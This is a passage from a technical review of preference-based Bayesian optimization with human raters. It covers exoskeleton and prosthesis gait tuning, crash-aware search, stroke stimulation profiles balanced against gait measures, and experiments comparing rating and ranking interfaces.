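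Wearers can say which of two gaits is better and also suggest which way to change the gait next. In simulations with six parameters, LineCoSpar reached high utilities after about 20 walks with suggestions, and took longer without them. However, the simulations made the problem easier, partly because every suggestion from the simulated wearer was a real improvement. The formula for the random utility functions, as printed, also reduces to a weighted sum of the parameters. Such a sum has no peak inside the allowed ranges, so the search only had to move each parameter in the right direction until it reached its limit. Finding the best gait is harder when the wearer prefers something in between, such as medium-length steps. The human trial had no group without suggestions, so nobody knows how much suggestions helped real wearers.

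### Six people and six parameters

For that trial, Tucker and colleagues recruited six able-bodied volunteers who had never worn an exoskeleton. LineCoSpar tuned six parameters for each of them:

| Parameter | Range |
| --- | --- |
| Step length | 8–18 cm |
| Step duration | 0.85–1.15 s |
| Step width | 25–30 cm |
| Maximum step height | 6.5–7.5 cm |
| Pelvis roll | 5.5–9.5° |
| Pelvis pitch | 10.5–14.5° |

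Each session consisted of about an hour of setup and an hour of testing. The volunteers started and stopped each walk themselves and could repeat a gait before answering. Thirty gait trials gave at most 29 comparisons and 30 suggestions per person.

The researchers then began testing the chosen gaits without telling the volunteers that the search had ended. In six more walks, each volunteer made four comparisons between the gait with the highest posterior mean and random gaits. Four people preferred the chosen gait every time, one preferred it three times and one only once, for a total of 20 out of 24. The chosen gaits differed a lot between volunteers. The tallest, at 1.85 metres, got 8-centimetre steps, while one who was 1.66 metres tall got 18-centimetre steps.

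LineCoSpar very probably found better gaits than random choice would have. If a wearer's answers are consistent, a gait picked at random has a one in five chance of being preferred to all four of the other random gaits it is compared with, so that result from a single wearer means little. Getting it from four of six wearers would happen by luck only about once in 60 such trials.

The check is much weaker evidence of how close those gaits were to the best ones. The share of random rivals that a setting beats estimates its soft Copeland score, and a setting can score highly while still being some distance from the peak. Suppose utility falls off equally in all directions from a peak in the middle of the ranges, and a setting is off by a fifth of the range on every parameter. It beats 75% of random rivals with two parameters, 87% with four, and 93% with six. The test gets easier as parameters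 are added because a larger share of the space lies far from the peak.

Comparing the final setting with a random one also can't show whether the search improved on a sensible default. *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* (2021) reports this harder comparison for one participant, after a different kind of algorithm had searched for a comfortable setting. The participant could select the final setting, a generic one and the search's starting setting in any order, and liked the starting setting best.

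### Two opposite kinds of stability

If every wearer's comfort followed the same physical measure, engineers could optimize that measure directly without asking wearers what they prefer. Tucker and colleagues looked for such a measure. In a statically stable gait, the body's centre of mass stays above the area covered by the feet, so the walker could stop mid-step without toppling. A dynamically stable gait relies on the next step to keep the body from falling. All of Atalante's gaits are dynamic, but some are closer to static than others.

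The researchers tried a measure that favours dynamic gaits, an opposite measure that favours static ones, and a four-term formula from robotics that includes the dynamic measure. To test the formula on each wearer, they fitted its weights to the choices of the other five. The table gives the share of each wearer's choices that each measure predicted correctly.

| Wearer | Four-term formula | Dynamic measure | Static measure |
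| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| 6 | 87.5% | 37.5% | 75% |

The formula predicted most choices by five of the wearers but hardly any by wearer 5, whose choices the static measure predicted perfectly. (Tucker and colleagues write that the dynamic measure alone also captures five of the six, but by their own figures it did no better than guessing for wearers 3 and 6.) Each percentage is based on only a handful of comparisons, but wearers 1 and 5 differed sharply. The gait that wearer 1 liked least and the one that wearer 5 liked most were both close to static. Building either measure into the gait library would have given one of them an uncomfortable walk. LineCoSpar fits a separate utility function to each wearer, so it can accommodate both preferences.

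### Ankles, hips and a knee

Most later trials used lighter devices that add some force to the wearer's own steps. Lee, Shetty and colleagues (2023), in *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons*, tuned four parameters for 13 people, with three searches each. Instead of a GP, they used an evolutionary algorithm to vary promising settings and a neural network, trained beforehand on other users' preferences, to rank the variations. The wearer then compared the new setting with their previous choice, according to the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station*.

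Two trials tuned six parameters of a hip exoskeleton without any data from earlier users. Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, asked only 12 questions, and each option lasted 20 seconds. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, asked 20 questions and chose both options by their upper confidence bounds, with more exploration for one than the other. Taddei and colleagues tuned four parameters of a motorized knee prosthesis. They used the line search on a coarse grid for three people, one of them an amputee, and the unrestricted search for a second amputee.

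| Trial | Device | People | Parameters | Comparisons per search | Wins for the chosen setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tucker and colleagues | Full-leg exoskeleton | 6 | 6 | Up to 29, plus suggestions | 83% against random rivals |
| Lee and colleagues | Ankle exoskeleton | 13 | 4 | Under 50 | 88% against random rivals |
| Ramella and colleagues | Hip exoskeleton | 8 | 6 | 12 | Mostly preferred to altered copies |
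| Liu and colleagues | Hip exoskeleton | 5 | 6 | 20 | 91% against random rivals |
| Taddei and colleagues, line search | Knee prosthesis | 3 | 4 | About 15 | 93% against random rivals |
| Taddei and colleagues, unrestricted search | Knee prosthesis | 1 | 4 | About 50 | 67% against random rivals |

The win rates can't be used to rank the methods, because the devices and the ranges and numbers of parameters all differ. The rates also depend on which alternatives the optimized settings were compared with. Liu and colleagues found that wearers picked the optimized torque curve less often when the random curve was closer to it.

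To make the comparisons hard, Ramella and colleagues created each rival profile by shifting one feature of the person's preferred profile, either a peak torque by 2 newton-metres or a timing by 7% of a stride. Most people stuck with their original choice, but four of the eight did not when the change was to the rise time, which is how long the torque takes to build up. The allowed range for rise time was only 10% of a stride, so this was a big shift, yet those four either couldn't feel it or didn't mind it. More questions would probably not have settled the rise time for them.

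Taddei and colleagues also tested the search by running it three times per person, and the results often disagreed. For one able-bodied participant, the stiffness of the knee as it bends ended up at the bottom of its range twice and at the top once. Yet the able-bodied participants picked their chosen settings over random ones 93% of the time. One explanation is that quite different settings can produce much the same result, as with the animated smoke. The second amputee's three searches gave quite different timings and stiffnesses, but the knee bent to between 51 and 55 degrees in all of them. This participant preferred a random setting in three of nine comparisons, and two of those three settings bent the knee almost exactly as far as the chosen one did.

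Some of the disagreement was probably noise. The second amputee's third search kept moving after the point where the first two had settled, which Taddei and colleagues attribute to fatigue. Participants also struggled to tell the options apart late in a search, when EUBO proposes pairs close to the estimated peak. The researchers suggest keeping the two options at least one *just-noticeable difference* apart, meaning the smallest change a person can reliably feel.

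The trials differ in what they do when a wearer feels no difference between two options. LineCoSpar discards the answer. Liu and colleagues record one win for each option, which they say reduces the uncertainty and leaves the estimated utilities unchanged. The estimates stay unchanged only if they were already equal. Otherwise they move closer together, which is reasonable because the wearer has just reported a near-tie. The unrestricted prosthesis search replaces one of the options and has the wearer compare again.

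Wearers can also tune the exoskeleton themselves. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 11 people a remote control for four timings of a hip exoskeleton. The participants settled on a favourite in about 11 minutes, after trying a median of 30.5 settings, and used 16.6% less energy with it than with the motors idle. An algorithm therefore has to beat a fairly good alternative, and no one has yet tested both methods on the same wearers. The algorithm is most likely to do better at exploring the settings, because people changed one timing at a time in 97.5% of their adjustments, and a typical person tried only about half of the range that the group covered. Someone who changes one parameter at a time can miss a good combination, for instance if longer steps only feel right when they are also slower.

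### Why so few answers were enough

None of these searches had more than six parameters, and engineers had worked to keep the number down. Taddei and colleagues, for example, fixed the knee's damping at a value from earlier research. Searches over dozens of parameters need further assumptions about which ones matter.

The rater was also unusually well placed to judge, because a wearer feels a setting's effect while walking and doesn't have to predict its effects later or on someone else. Each walk was short, so repeating one took little time, and Liu and colleagues' whole session, including the final checks, took about 20 minutes.

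Finally, the options were already safe before the wearers answered any questions. Atalante's gaits came from a library of stable ones, and Ramella and colleagues kept the peak torques between 5 and 8 newton-metres so that every profile would be comfortable. Limits like these protect the wearer and remove most of the bad settings before the search begins, so they partly explain a good result after 12 or 20 answers.

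### When a setting fails outright

For some machines, nobody knows the safe ranges in advance. A drone learning a backflip may hit the floor, and if both flips in a duel end that way, the user has nothing to compare. If only one does, ordinary PBO records a single loss, which understates how bad the result was. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) lets the user report a crash as well as a preference. A crash can be any result that the user rejects outright, even if nothing breaks.

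CrashPBO turns each crash report into extra data. It adds a virtual duel between every crashed setting and every successful one, whichever came first, and the successful setting wins. Twelve successes and three crashes produce 36 virtual duels, in addition to the user's real answers. The GP then assigns low utility to settings near each crash, so the acquisition function tends to avoid them. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

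Menn and colleagues tested this on simulated functions where about half of all settings crashed. When each new setting faced the best one so far, crashes fell from 30% of experiments to 11%. When both settings in a duel were new, crashes fell from 18% to 12%. The new mechanism also led to slightly better final settings in both cases. Comparing each setting with the previous one, as LineCoSpar does, caused the most crashes with or without the mechanism. One drawback of comparing with the best setting is that the user has to remember it or run it again.

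The clearest test on real hardware was swinging a motorized pendulum upright. It failed in 4 of 20 attempts with CrashPBO, 8 with ordinary EUBO and 9 with random settings. With a small weight attached, it failed 6, 8 and 12 times respectively. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could partly be luck. Three lab members also tuned a drone's backflip, with 15 trials and two or three crashes each. One ended up preferring a small flip, another a round one and the third a fast one.

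CrashPBO learns that a region is dangerous only by crashing there, and it doesn't guarantee safety. That is acceptable for a small drone, where a crash typically lengthened a trial from 25 seconds to 75. But the first fall could hurt a person in an exoskeleton, so preset ranges would still be necessary. Crash reports would be useful mainly for marking gaits that are safe but that the wearer never wants to feel again.

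## Stroke patients, clinicians and measured gait

In the exoskeleton trials, researchers checked a chosen setting by asking the wearer to compare it again. That test shows whether the wearer likes the setting, but a stroke patient also needs the device to improve their walking. Choe, Chappell and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Biomechanics and Preference in Assistive Device Tuning via Metric-Regularized Optimization*, investigated whether the assistance people prefer also improves their gait.

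The researchers recruited nine people with one leg weakened by a stroke, which most had had years earlier. Electrodes over the calf made the muscle contract while the weak leg was on the ground, which helps the foot push off. The researchers varied the timing and strength of the stimulation in five steps each, giving 25 stimulation profiles. The patients walked on a treadmill, alternating between 30 seconds of stimulation and 30 seconds without. They compared each profile with the previous one and said which felt safer, which was more comfortable and which assisted them more. In addition, 36 clinicians answered the same three questions from videos that showed the two profiles side by side, producing 96 sets of answers, each about one patient.

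The researchers fixed the order of the profiles in advance, so this was not a PBO search. They made the jumps between successive profiles large enough for patients to feel. Because every patient tried all 25 profiles, the data cover the whole range of settings, not just the region a search would have concentrated on.

Choe and colleagues discarded sets of answers that showed an order bias, such as always favouring the first option. They then modelled each person's preferences with Chu and Ghahramani's method, using one GP per question. They used other GPs to model 20 gait measures from cameras and force plates. Each measure was the change from the patient's unassisted walk just before, so zero means the stimulation made no difference.

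### Losses in both directions

The models predict which profile each person would like best and which would be best for each gait measure. The table gives the median predicted changes in three gait measures, with preference based on the question about assistance. Propulsive impulse is the total forward push of the weak leg during a step, per kilogram of body mass. The stance–swing ratio compares how long that leg spends on the ground and in the air. The researchers counted a reduction in the angle between foot and floor at first contact as an improvement.

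| Gait measure | Profile best for that measure | Patients' favourite | Clinicians' favourite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foot-to-floor angle (radians) | −0.132 | +0.032 | +0.060 |
| Propulsive impulse (N·s/kg) | +0.068 | −0.030 | 0.000 |
| Stance–swing ratio | +0.201 | +0.031 | +0.057 |

All the favourites did significantly worse than the best profile for the measure, which was almost inevitable because no profile can beat the predicted maximum. Comparing them with no stimulation is more informative. The profile that patients thought assisted them most typically left them with slightly less push than no stimulation, although results varied a lot between patients. The clinicians' favourites made no difference to the push.

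Preference was also low when the software maximized a gait measure. On a scale where 0 is a person's average over the profiles and 1 is their favourite, the profile with the most propulsion had a median score of −0.11 among patients and −0.10 among clinicians. The profile with the best stance–swing ratio scored −0.32 among patients and −0.05 among clinicians, and the one with the best foot angle scored −0.18 and −0.21. A profile picked at random would score about 0, so optimizing these gait measures did no better on preference than random choice.

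Scores this close to zero, with a wide spread between people, suggest that preference and gait were largely unrelated rather than opposed. Some of this could be noise. Each patient compared each pair only once, after half a minute of walking, and random answers would also look unrelated to gait. The true gap between preference and gait may therefore be smaller than it appears in the models.

### What a wearer can feel

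Some benefits are too small for the person to notice. In *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?* (Medrano, Thomas and Rouse, 2022), ten able-bodied people walked in ankle exoskeletons whose assistance changed every two minutes. After each change, participants said whether they were working harder than before, while a mask measured their energy use. On average, energy use had to change by 22.7% before they could tell the direction of the change 75% of the time. Good exoskeletons reduce energy use by about 14%. According to the fitted curve, a person with the average threshold would judge a 14% change correctly about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

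People may also notice a benefit but care more about something else. *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans* (Young, Foss and colleagues, 2017) found no relationship between hip exoskeleton wearers' preferences and energy savings. Nine of the ten participants preferred help with swinging the leg forward, although help with pushing it back tended to save more energy.

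Even an optimizer that found the exact peak of a patient's utility function would therefore optimize only what the patient can perceive and values. Asking more or better questions brings the search closer to that peak, but the peak may be far from the best gait. Language model training is limited in the same way when raters can't judge the model's work.

The settings people prefer are sometimes also the ones that help them. In the remote-control trial by Schäfer and colleagues, every participant used 12 to 22% less energy at their favourite setting than with the motors idle. The five wearers in the hip exoskeleton trial by Liu and colleagues used 14.5 to 15.4% less than in unassisted walking. Neither group was trying to save energy. Schäfer and colleagues also shifted each timing by up to 8% of a stride and found no significant change in the savings, so their participants could choose by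 comfort within a fairly wide range and still save energy. Relying on preference alone was riskier for the stroke patients, because their profiles ranged from helpful to harmful.

### What patients and clinicians responded to

Choe and colleagues next looked for features of gait that might explain the preferences. They reduced the recordings of each patient's movements and forces to 96 components, each describing one pattern of change over a stride. Hardly any component alone correlated even moderately with a person's preferences. But a weighted sum of three or four, picked one at a time to improve the fit, reached a correlation above 0.8.

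That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a smooth preference landscape with only two parameters has a simple shape, perhaps a slope and one peak. Three or four surfaces picked from 96 could reproduce many such shapes by chance. The researchers also fitted and scored the sums on the same profiles. The result shows that a few gait features can summarize a person's preferences, but not that the person was paying attention to those features.

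The selected features varied greatly from person to person. Hip torque came closest to being a common factor. It was among the top three components for four of the seven patients when the question was about assistance, but that could have been chance. Tucker and colleagues' exoskeleton wearers also shared no single measure of comfort.

Patients and clinicians differed in several ways:

- **Safety.** Clinicians' judgments of safety took more components to approximate than patients' did. Choe and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have considered more aspects of the gait, or found it harder to form a view from video. Noisier answers could have had the same effect.
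- **Visible movement.** The movement of the pelvis mattered more than expected for clinicians on all three questions. In judging safety, they relied more on movements than on forces, which a video can't show. Patients can feel forces, but forces were not especially important for them either.
- **Separate criteria.** A clinician's answers on safety, comfort and assistance were strongly correlated, as if most clinicians were making one overall judgment. For patients, the ankle seemed to matter more for assistance and the knee for safety, but nine patients were too few to confirm this.

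An earlier experiment, *Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists* (Shepherd and Rouse, 2020), measured this kind of disagreement more directly. Seven amputees walked on an artificial foot with adjustable stiffness while prosthetists, the specialists who fit such feet, watched. After each walk, everyone silently indicated whether the foot should be stiffer or softer. On average, the prosthetists preferred feet 26% stiffer than the amputees did, and they were much less consistent. If a foot was 10% stiffer than their own ideal, a typical amputee would ask for a softer one about 96% of the time, and a typical prosthetist about 67%.

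An amputee can be consistent and still be wrong about what will help in the long run. Shepherd and Rouse then let each amputee and a prosthetist agree on a stiffness. One amputee with very consistent preferences moved well towards the prosthetist's choice, explaining that the prosthetist might know what was best long-term. In another pair, the prosthetist deferred to the amputee because the changes were too small to see. *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness* (Clites, Shepherd and colleagues, 2021) notes that nobody knows whether the settings users prefer are good for them over the long term.

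If researchers knew which outcomes a person valued, they could tune a new device without questioning that person from scratch. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, propose a method that learns two models at once. One predicts how a setting will change measured outcomes, such as energy use, and the other uses comparisons to estimate how much the person values those outcomes. The method worked on 30 simulated users, but Park and Collins have not yet tested it on people. It also requires researchers to measure the outcomes that matter to the person.

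### Maximizing preference without making gait worse

Choe and colleagues' own remedy is *metric-regularized preference maximization*, which looks for the profile a patient likes best among those that should not make chosen aspects of gait worse. It has four steps:

1. **Model everything.** Fit a GP to the patient's preferences, P(a), where a is a stimulation profile, and one to each gait measure, Mⱼ(a). A positive Mⱼ(a) means that the measure should improve on unassisted walking.
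2. **Choose the measures to protect.** Approximate P(a) by a weighted sum of the gait measures, and keep those with the largest weights wⱼ, ignoring the sign.
3. **Calculate the penalties.** For each of these measures, the penalty is

   gⱼ(a) = (|wⱼ| / σⱼ) × min(Mⱼ(a), 0)

   where σⱼ is how much the measure normally varies when the patient walks unassisted. The penalty is zero if the measure should improve and negative if it should get worse.
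4. **Pick the profile.** Choose the a that maximizes P(a) + α Σ gⱼ(a). The number α sets how heavily the penalties count.

Suppose a patient's favourite profile has a preference score of 1.0 but is expected to reduce propulsion by 0.03, while another profile scores 0.6 and is expected to increase it by 0.02. With a weight of 0.5 and a normal variation of 0.02, the penalty for the favourite is 25 × (−0.03) = −0.75. At α = 0.3 the favourite still scores higher, 0.78 against 0.60. At α = 1 its score falls to 0.25, and the method picks the other profile. A small α therefore lets some harm through. The method also gives no bonus for increasing propulsion, so it discourages harm but does not seek the largest benefit.

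At α ≈ 3.2, protecting the most important measure raised the median preference score to 1.00, from −0.40 when the software maximized that measure alone. At least half the patients therefore kept practically all of their preferred assistance. Protecting ten measures lowered the median to 0.55, because improving one aspect of gait often worsens another, so fewer profiles remain acceptable.

Gait improved most for the patients whose favourite profiles had been harmful. On a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the best that any profile could do, the lower quartile rose from −0.62 to 0.05 with one protected measure. With ten, it rose from −0.43 to −0.01, so about a quarter of the results were still at or slightly below zero. For one patient, the researchers protected three measures and predicted these changes from unassisted walking:

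| Gait measure | Worst profile | Patient's favourite | Balanced profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak hip abduction | −21.2% | −7.5% | +7.4% |
| Peak ankle torque | −12.5% | −4.5% | +6.8% |
| Peak knee extension torque | −53.3% | −15.8% | +11.4% |

The main limit is that no patient came back to walk with a balanced profile. Choe and colleagues tested the method on data they had already collected, and used the same models to choose each profile and to score it. Because the method penalizes predicted harm, the profiles it chooses will show little predicted harm. The real effect could be worse, especially since the penalty ignores the GP's uncertainty about each prediction. A more cautious version could require an improvement even at the pessimistic end of the predicted range.

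Another weakness is that the method protects the aspects of gait that best explain the patient's preferences, which may not be the ones that matter most for recovery. If a patient can't feel a harmful change, the measure that records it may get a small weight and no protection. A clinician could fix this by choosing the measures and their weights directly, and steps 3 and 4 would work the same way.

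### Mapping the whole trade-off

The patients only compared stimulated profiles with one another, so they could not say that they preferred no stimulation, though some may have. In *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton*, Janwani, Lerner and colleagues (2026) tuned three parameters of a hip exoskeleton for three able-bodied people, one of whom was most comfortable with the device switched off. The same person used the least energy when the torque that helps swing the leg forward was close to its maximum.

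Janwani and colleagues look for the *Pareto set* instead of using a penalty. A setting belongs to this set if no other setting improves comfort or energy use without worsening the other. Each person tried 24 settings for three minutes each, rated their comfort from 1 to 5 and wore a mask that measured energy use. One GP modelled comfort and another modelled energy use. For most of the settings, the software weighted the two goals at random and looked for the setting with the highest expected improvement under those weights, so nobody had to decide in advance how much comfort a given energy saving was worth.

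These predictions were tested by having each person walk with three new settings from their Pareto set, whereas the balanced profiles for stroke patients had no such test. The models had correctly predicted 17 of the 18 pairwise rankings for comfort and energy use. The session took three to four hours, compared with 20 minutes for Liu and colleagues' preference search, and someone still has to pick one setting from the set. The best setting may also change with practice, since the two newcomers were most comfortable with low torque, while the only participant who had used the device before found high torque both comfortable and efficient.

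## An experiment with 360 raters and six answer forms

Most of the searches so far asked people to choose between two options, but the animation gallery showed four clips at once, and the trial that mapped comfort against energy use had wearers rate each setting from 1 to 5. Ou, Mayer and colleagues tested how the form of the question affects the search. They ran the experiment in 2022 and published it in October 2026 as *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*.

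Each participant tuned either text summaries or photo colours. The summaries came from a small language model and had four adjustable parameters, two for the length of the text and two for how randomly the model picked its words. The photos had five: brightness, contrast, saturation, colour temperature and tint. Everyone did the task for three news articles or three photos. In the first four rounds, the software showed settings spread roughly evenly over the allowed ranges. From the fifth round, an optimizer chose them, and participants could stop as soon as they were satisfied. No search went beyond 20 rounds.

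The researchers collected data from 635 people online and kept 360, removing those who answered implausibly fast or gave inconsistent personal details, among others. That left 30 people for each combination of task and answer form. The six forms were:

| Form | Options shown | What the rater does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single rating | 1 | Moves a slider |
| Pairwise choice | 2 | Picks the better one or calls them equal |
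| Several ratings | 4 | Moves a slider for each |
| Strict ranking | 4 | Puts them in order, without ties |
| Ranking with ties | 4 | Puts them in order, with ties allowed |
| Ranking with distances | 4 | Places each under one of five labels, from "terrible" to "excellent" |

Every form also had an "I don't know" option.

### Time and number of rounds

Judging four options takes longer than judging two. In the fitted models, a round of pairwise choice took about 40 seconds for summaries and 7 for photos. The forms with four options took about 70 seconds for summaries and 20 to 22 for photos. But a strict ranking of four options gives six pairwise comparisons, so rankings still produced more comparisons per minute.

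Ou and colleagues conclude that longer lists don't slow people down per option, which holds for summaries but not for photos. The models estimate that people took about 19 seconds per summary in a pair and 18 in a ranking with distances. The estimates per photo are 3.4 seconds in a pair and 5.5 in a ranking with distances.

With the single rating, people spent longer on each option than with pairwise choice or several ratings, and they also went through more rounds. The paper reports no significant differences in rounds among the other five forms, but its statistics for photos show more rounds with pairwise choice than with ranking with ties, as one would expect if each pairwise answer carries less information.

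A typical search using ranking with distances lasted about seven rounds for summaries and nine for photos. The optimizer played no part in the first four rounds, so it chose only three to five. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people answer than of how well an optimizer can search with each form.

### Ties and "I don't know"

Raters recorded the most ties when ranking with distances, about four times as many as in pairwise choice for summaries and 15 times as many for photos. However, four options contain six pairs that can tie, while a pairwise choice contains only one. Ranking with ties is a fairer comparison because it also shows four options. Ranking with distances still produced about twice as many ties as that form for summaries, and more than twice as many for photos. Some of these ties may occur because there are only five labels, so a rater can give two good options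 the same label despite slightly preferring one.

Strict ranking has no way to record a tie. For summaries, people using it answered "I don't know" about seven times as often as people ranking with distances, and many who gave that answer had probably found two options equally good. For photos, "I don't know" was also more common with pairwise choice and with ranking with ties than with distances. Both of those forms allow ties, so the lack of a tie option doesn't explain every "I don't know". A slider's midpoint is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean either "average" or "no idea".

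### Did the results get better?

Summaries became shorter as the searches went on, but their word overlap with a human-written summary didn't change, so they apparently lost no obvious content. Their length differed by only about a word between answer forms. The paper says ranking with distances did better here, but by the signs of its estimates, pairwise choice and strict ranking did better. The photo measures show how much the colours changed from the original, not whether the photo looks better.

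The main evidence for ranking with distances comes from two other measures, the raters' own scores for the results and the utility that the GP inferred from their choices. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares each form with ranking with distances.

| Form | Measure | Summaries | Photos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single rating | Raters' scores | 0.08 lower | 0.12 lower |
| Several ratings | Raters' scores | No clear difference | 0.18 lower |
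| Pairwise choice | Inferred utility | 0.23 higher | 0.17 lower |
| Strict ranking | Inferred utility | No clear difference | 0.06 lower |
| Ranking with ties | Inferred utility | No clear difference | 0.06 lower |

Ou and colleagues write that ranking with distances beat every other form in both tasks, but their figures support this only for photos. The differences of 0.06 are also weak evidence, because the paper reports dozens of comparisons, and a few would reach significance by chance.

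*The Intelligence in the Loop* (Ou, 2023), a doctoral thesis, fitted trend lines to the same data. In each task, whichever of pairwise choice and distances had the higher average inferred utility finished lower. For summaries, utility fell from 0.58 to 0.39 with pairwise choice and rose from 0.27 to 0.70 with distances. For photos, it rose from 0.22 to 0.64 with pairwise choice and from 0.37 to 0.59 with distances.

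These numbers probably cannot be used to rank the forms. Inferred utilities have no fixed units, so 0.7 in one person's model is not necessarily better than 0.5 in another's. The raters' scores have a similar weakness, because a point on a slider from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" is not the same as a label such as "good".

Satisfaction is easier to interpret, but no form clearly won. Average satisfaction was above 50 out of 100 for every form in both tasks. For summaries, the fitted averages were 69 for pairwise choice, 65 for ranking with distances and 56 to 59 for the other forms with four options. For photos, all the averages were between 58 and 64. Ranking with distances differed significantly from only one of these forms, "several ratings", and only for summaries. Ou and colleagues state that people were more satisfied with lists than with pairs, but when they compared pairwise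 choice with ranking with ties, satisfaction was higher with ranking for photos and with pairwise choice for summaries.

People who tuned photos felt they had given clearer feedback with distances than with pairs (83 points versus 69). There was no such difference for summaries.

### The case for ranking with distances

Ou and colleagues recommend ranking with distances when a system can ask only a few questions, and pairwise choice when quick decisions matter most. They argue that "first" in an ordinary ranking means only the best of the four options in that round. If all four options in the next round are worse, one of them still comes first, and the system can't detect the drop from the rankings unless some option appears in both rounds. A label such as "good" means roughly the same thing throughout the search, so it allows comparison between rounds.

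The labels may also remind people of their earlier judgments. Nobarany, Oram and colleagues call this *recall support* in *The Design Space of Opinion Measurement Interfaces*, an earlier study of rating and ranking forms. They found that people rated more accurately, and no more slowly, when they could see their own past ratings.

The argument is plausible, but the experiment barely tested it. For all three kinds of ranking, the optimizer used the order of the options and discarded ties and "I don't know" answers. Going by the paper's description, it didn't use the distances either. Any benefit from the extra information the recommended form collected must therefore have come from people ranking the options differently.

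The optimizers also varied between forms. The two kinds of rating used expected improvement on numerical scores, and pairwise choice used EUBO. The rankings used an extension of EUBO that fits one GP to the rankings and a second to the utilities inferred by the first. All of them beat random search on four artificial test functions, but they may not be equally good, so a difference between sliders and pairs could come from the optimizer instead of the form. Comparing the three rankings is the cleanest test of the form because they shared an optimizer. In that comparison, the advantage of distances was 0.06 for photos and zero for summaries.

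### Searches that never satisfied the user

In *The Human in the Infinite Loop*, Ou, Buschek and colleagues (2022) had earlier studied a search that often failed. The software had nine parameters and simplified 3D models by removing as many polygons as possible while preserving their appearance. In each round the user rated four versions from 1 to 5, or 0 if faulty, and the software converted the ratings into pairwise preferences for PBO.

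Two professional 3D artists used it at work for three months. They started 549 searches and ended 415 of them after the first round, without asking for any optimization. Of the other 134, only 16 ended with a satisfactory model. In a laboratory study, 20 people, most of them new to 3D modelling, did ten searches each, and 97 of those 200 searches ended satisfactorily within the 11-round limit.

The artists' 12% success rate excludes searches in which one of the first four versions was already good enough. The laboratory trends have a similar bias. The average rating clearly rose in only four of the 79 searches that lasted at least four rounds, but those 79 exclude people who were satisfied early and stopped. Even so, searches failed half the time in the laboratory, which is a poor result, and the interviews with the artists suggest some reasons.

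One artist gave two identical models of a head a 4 and a 1 in the same round. Another version in that round got a 3, so the software learned that one copy was better than that version and the other was worse. The artist explained that the ratings depended on what had come before, and admitted to a habit of calling one model "terrible" in every round. The artist had also sometimes stopped giving high scores after having "decided on a different objective", such as better appearance even if it took more polygons.

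The other artist gave full marks to a wheel with faulty geometry at the back. The software had shown it from the front, and the artist hadn't turned it round. The artist was also frustrated to see flawed versions after a fairly good one. An optimizer that explores will keep producing such versions, and a user who doesn't know why may think the search is getting worse.

Ou and colleagues suggest telling users when the software is exploring and letting them save good results for later comparison. They also propose highlighting what has changed between versions, and occasionally showing an old result again to check whether the user still gives it the same rating. They didn't test any of these remedies.

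### Novices and experienced raters

If poor judgment were the main problem, more experienced raters should get better results. *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality* (Ou, Mayer and Butz, 2023) tested this with 60 people, 20 each for summaries, photos and 3D models. Everyone ranked four options and indicated the distances between them. The researchers divided each group into novices, intermediates and experienced users by self-rated skill, how long they had worked in the field and how recently.

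Novices matched the experienced users on every measure of quality except the distance between the original and simplified surfaces of the 3D models, where the difference was barely significant. The novices were also more satisfied with the results. The experienced users went through more rounds in the photo task, perhaps because they noticed more flaws.

This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter. Each group had only six or seven people, and the expertise labels were relative, since nobody in the photo or 3D tasks claimed to be an expert and nobody in the 3D task had as much as a year of work experience. Summary quality also didn't change measurably from round to round, whoever was rating. Novices may have matched experienced users because the answers had little effect on the output. Ou and colleagues partly accept this, writing that when people can't judge the output well, the result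 reflects the algorithm's performance.

Expertise did change how people expressed uncertainty. Novices answered "I don't know" more often than experienced users in the 3D task, and experienced users recorded more ties in the photo task. Someone who knows the field can recognize that two results are equally good, while a newcomer may be unable to tell.

### Why answers don't fit together

A PBO algorithm treats all inconsistent answers as noise. The three studies point to several causes of inconsistency, and asking raters more questions helps with only some of them.

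The link function describes random errors, such as a wrong click or a moment's inattention. These errors favour neither option in the long run, so repeating a question or asking about similar settings will average them out.

Indifferent raters also answer at random if the form requires them to pick a winner. Asking them again only produces another random answer, and they would save time by reporting a tie. The optimizer in the 360-rater experiment discarded ties, which wasted those answers.

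When a rater's goal drifts, the answers before and after the change can both be sensible, but no single utility function fits them all. Asking more questions then makes the model more confident in a mixture of the two goals. Showing old pairs again can help detect the change, because slips cause scattered reversals, whereas a new goal reverses the answers to many of the older pairs and few of the recent ones. The software could then give the older answers less weight or start again.

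Not knowing is the hardest cause to detect. A rater who is aware of it can choose "I don't know", as novices did with the 3D models, but the artist who gave the faulty wheel full marks was unaware of any problem and needed to see the back of the wheel. Asking the artist to rate it again from the same camera angle would probably have produced the same rating, and a consistency check would have counted that rating as reliable.

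## Modelling answers that contradict each other

A hearing-aid wearer might prefer setting A to B, B to C, and C to A. The standard PBO model has to treat at least one of these answers as a random error, because no three utilities fit the circle. The gaps around it always cancel out:

(f(A) − f(B)) + (f(B) − f(C)) + (f(C) − f(A)) = 0

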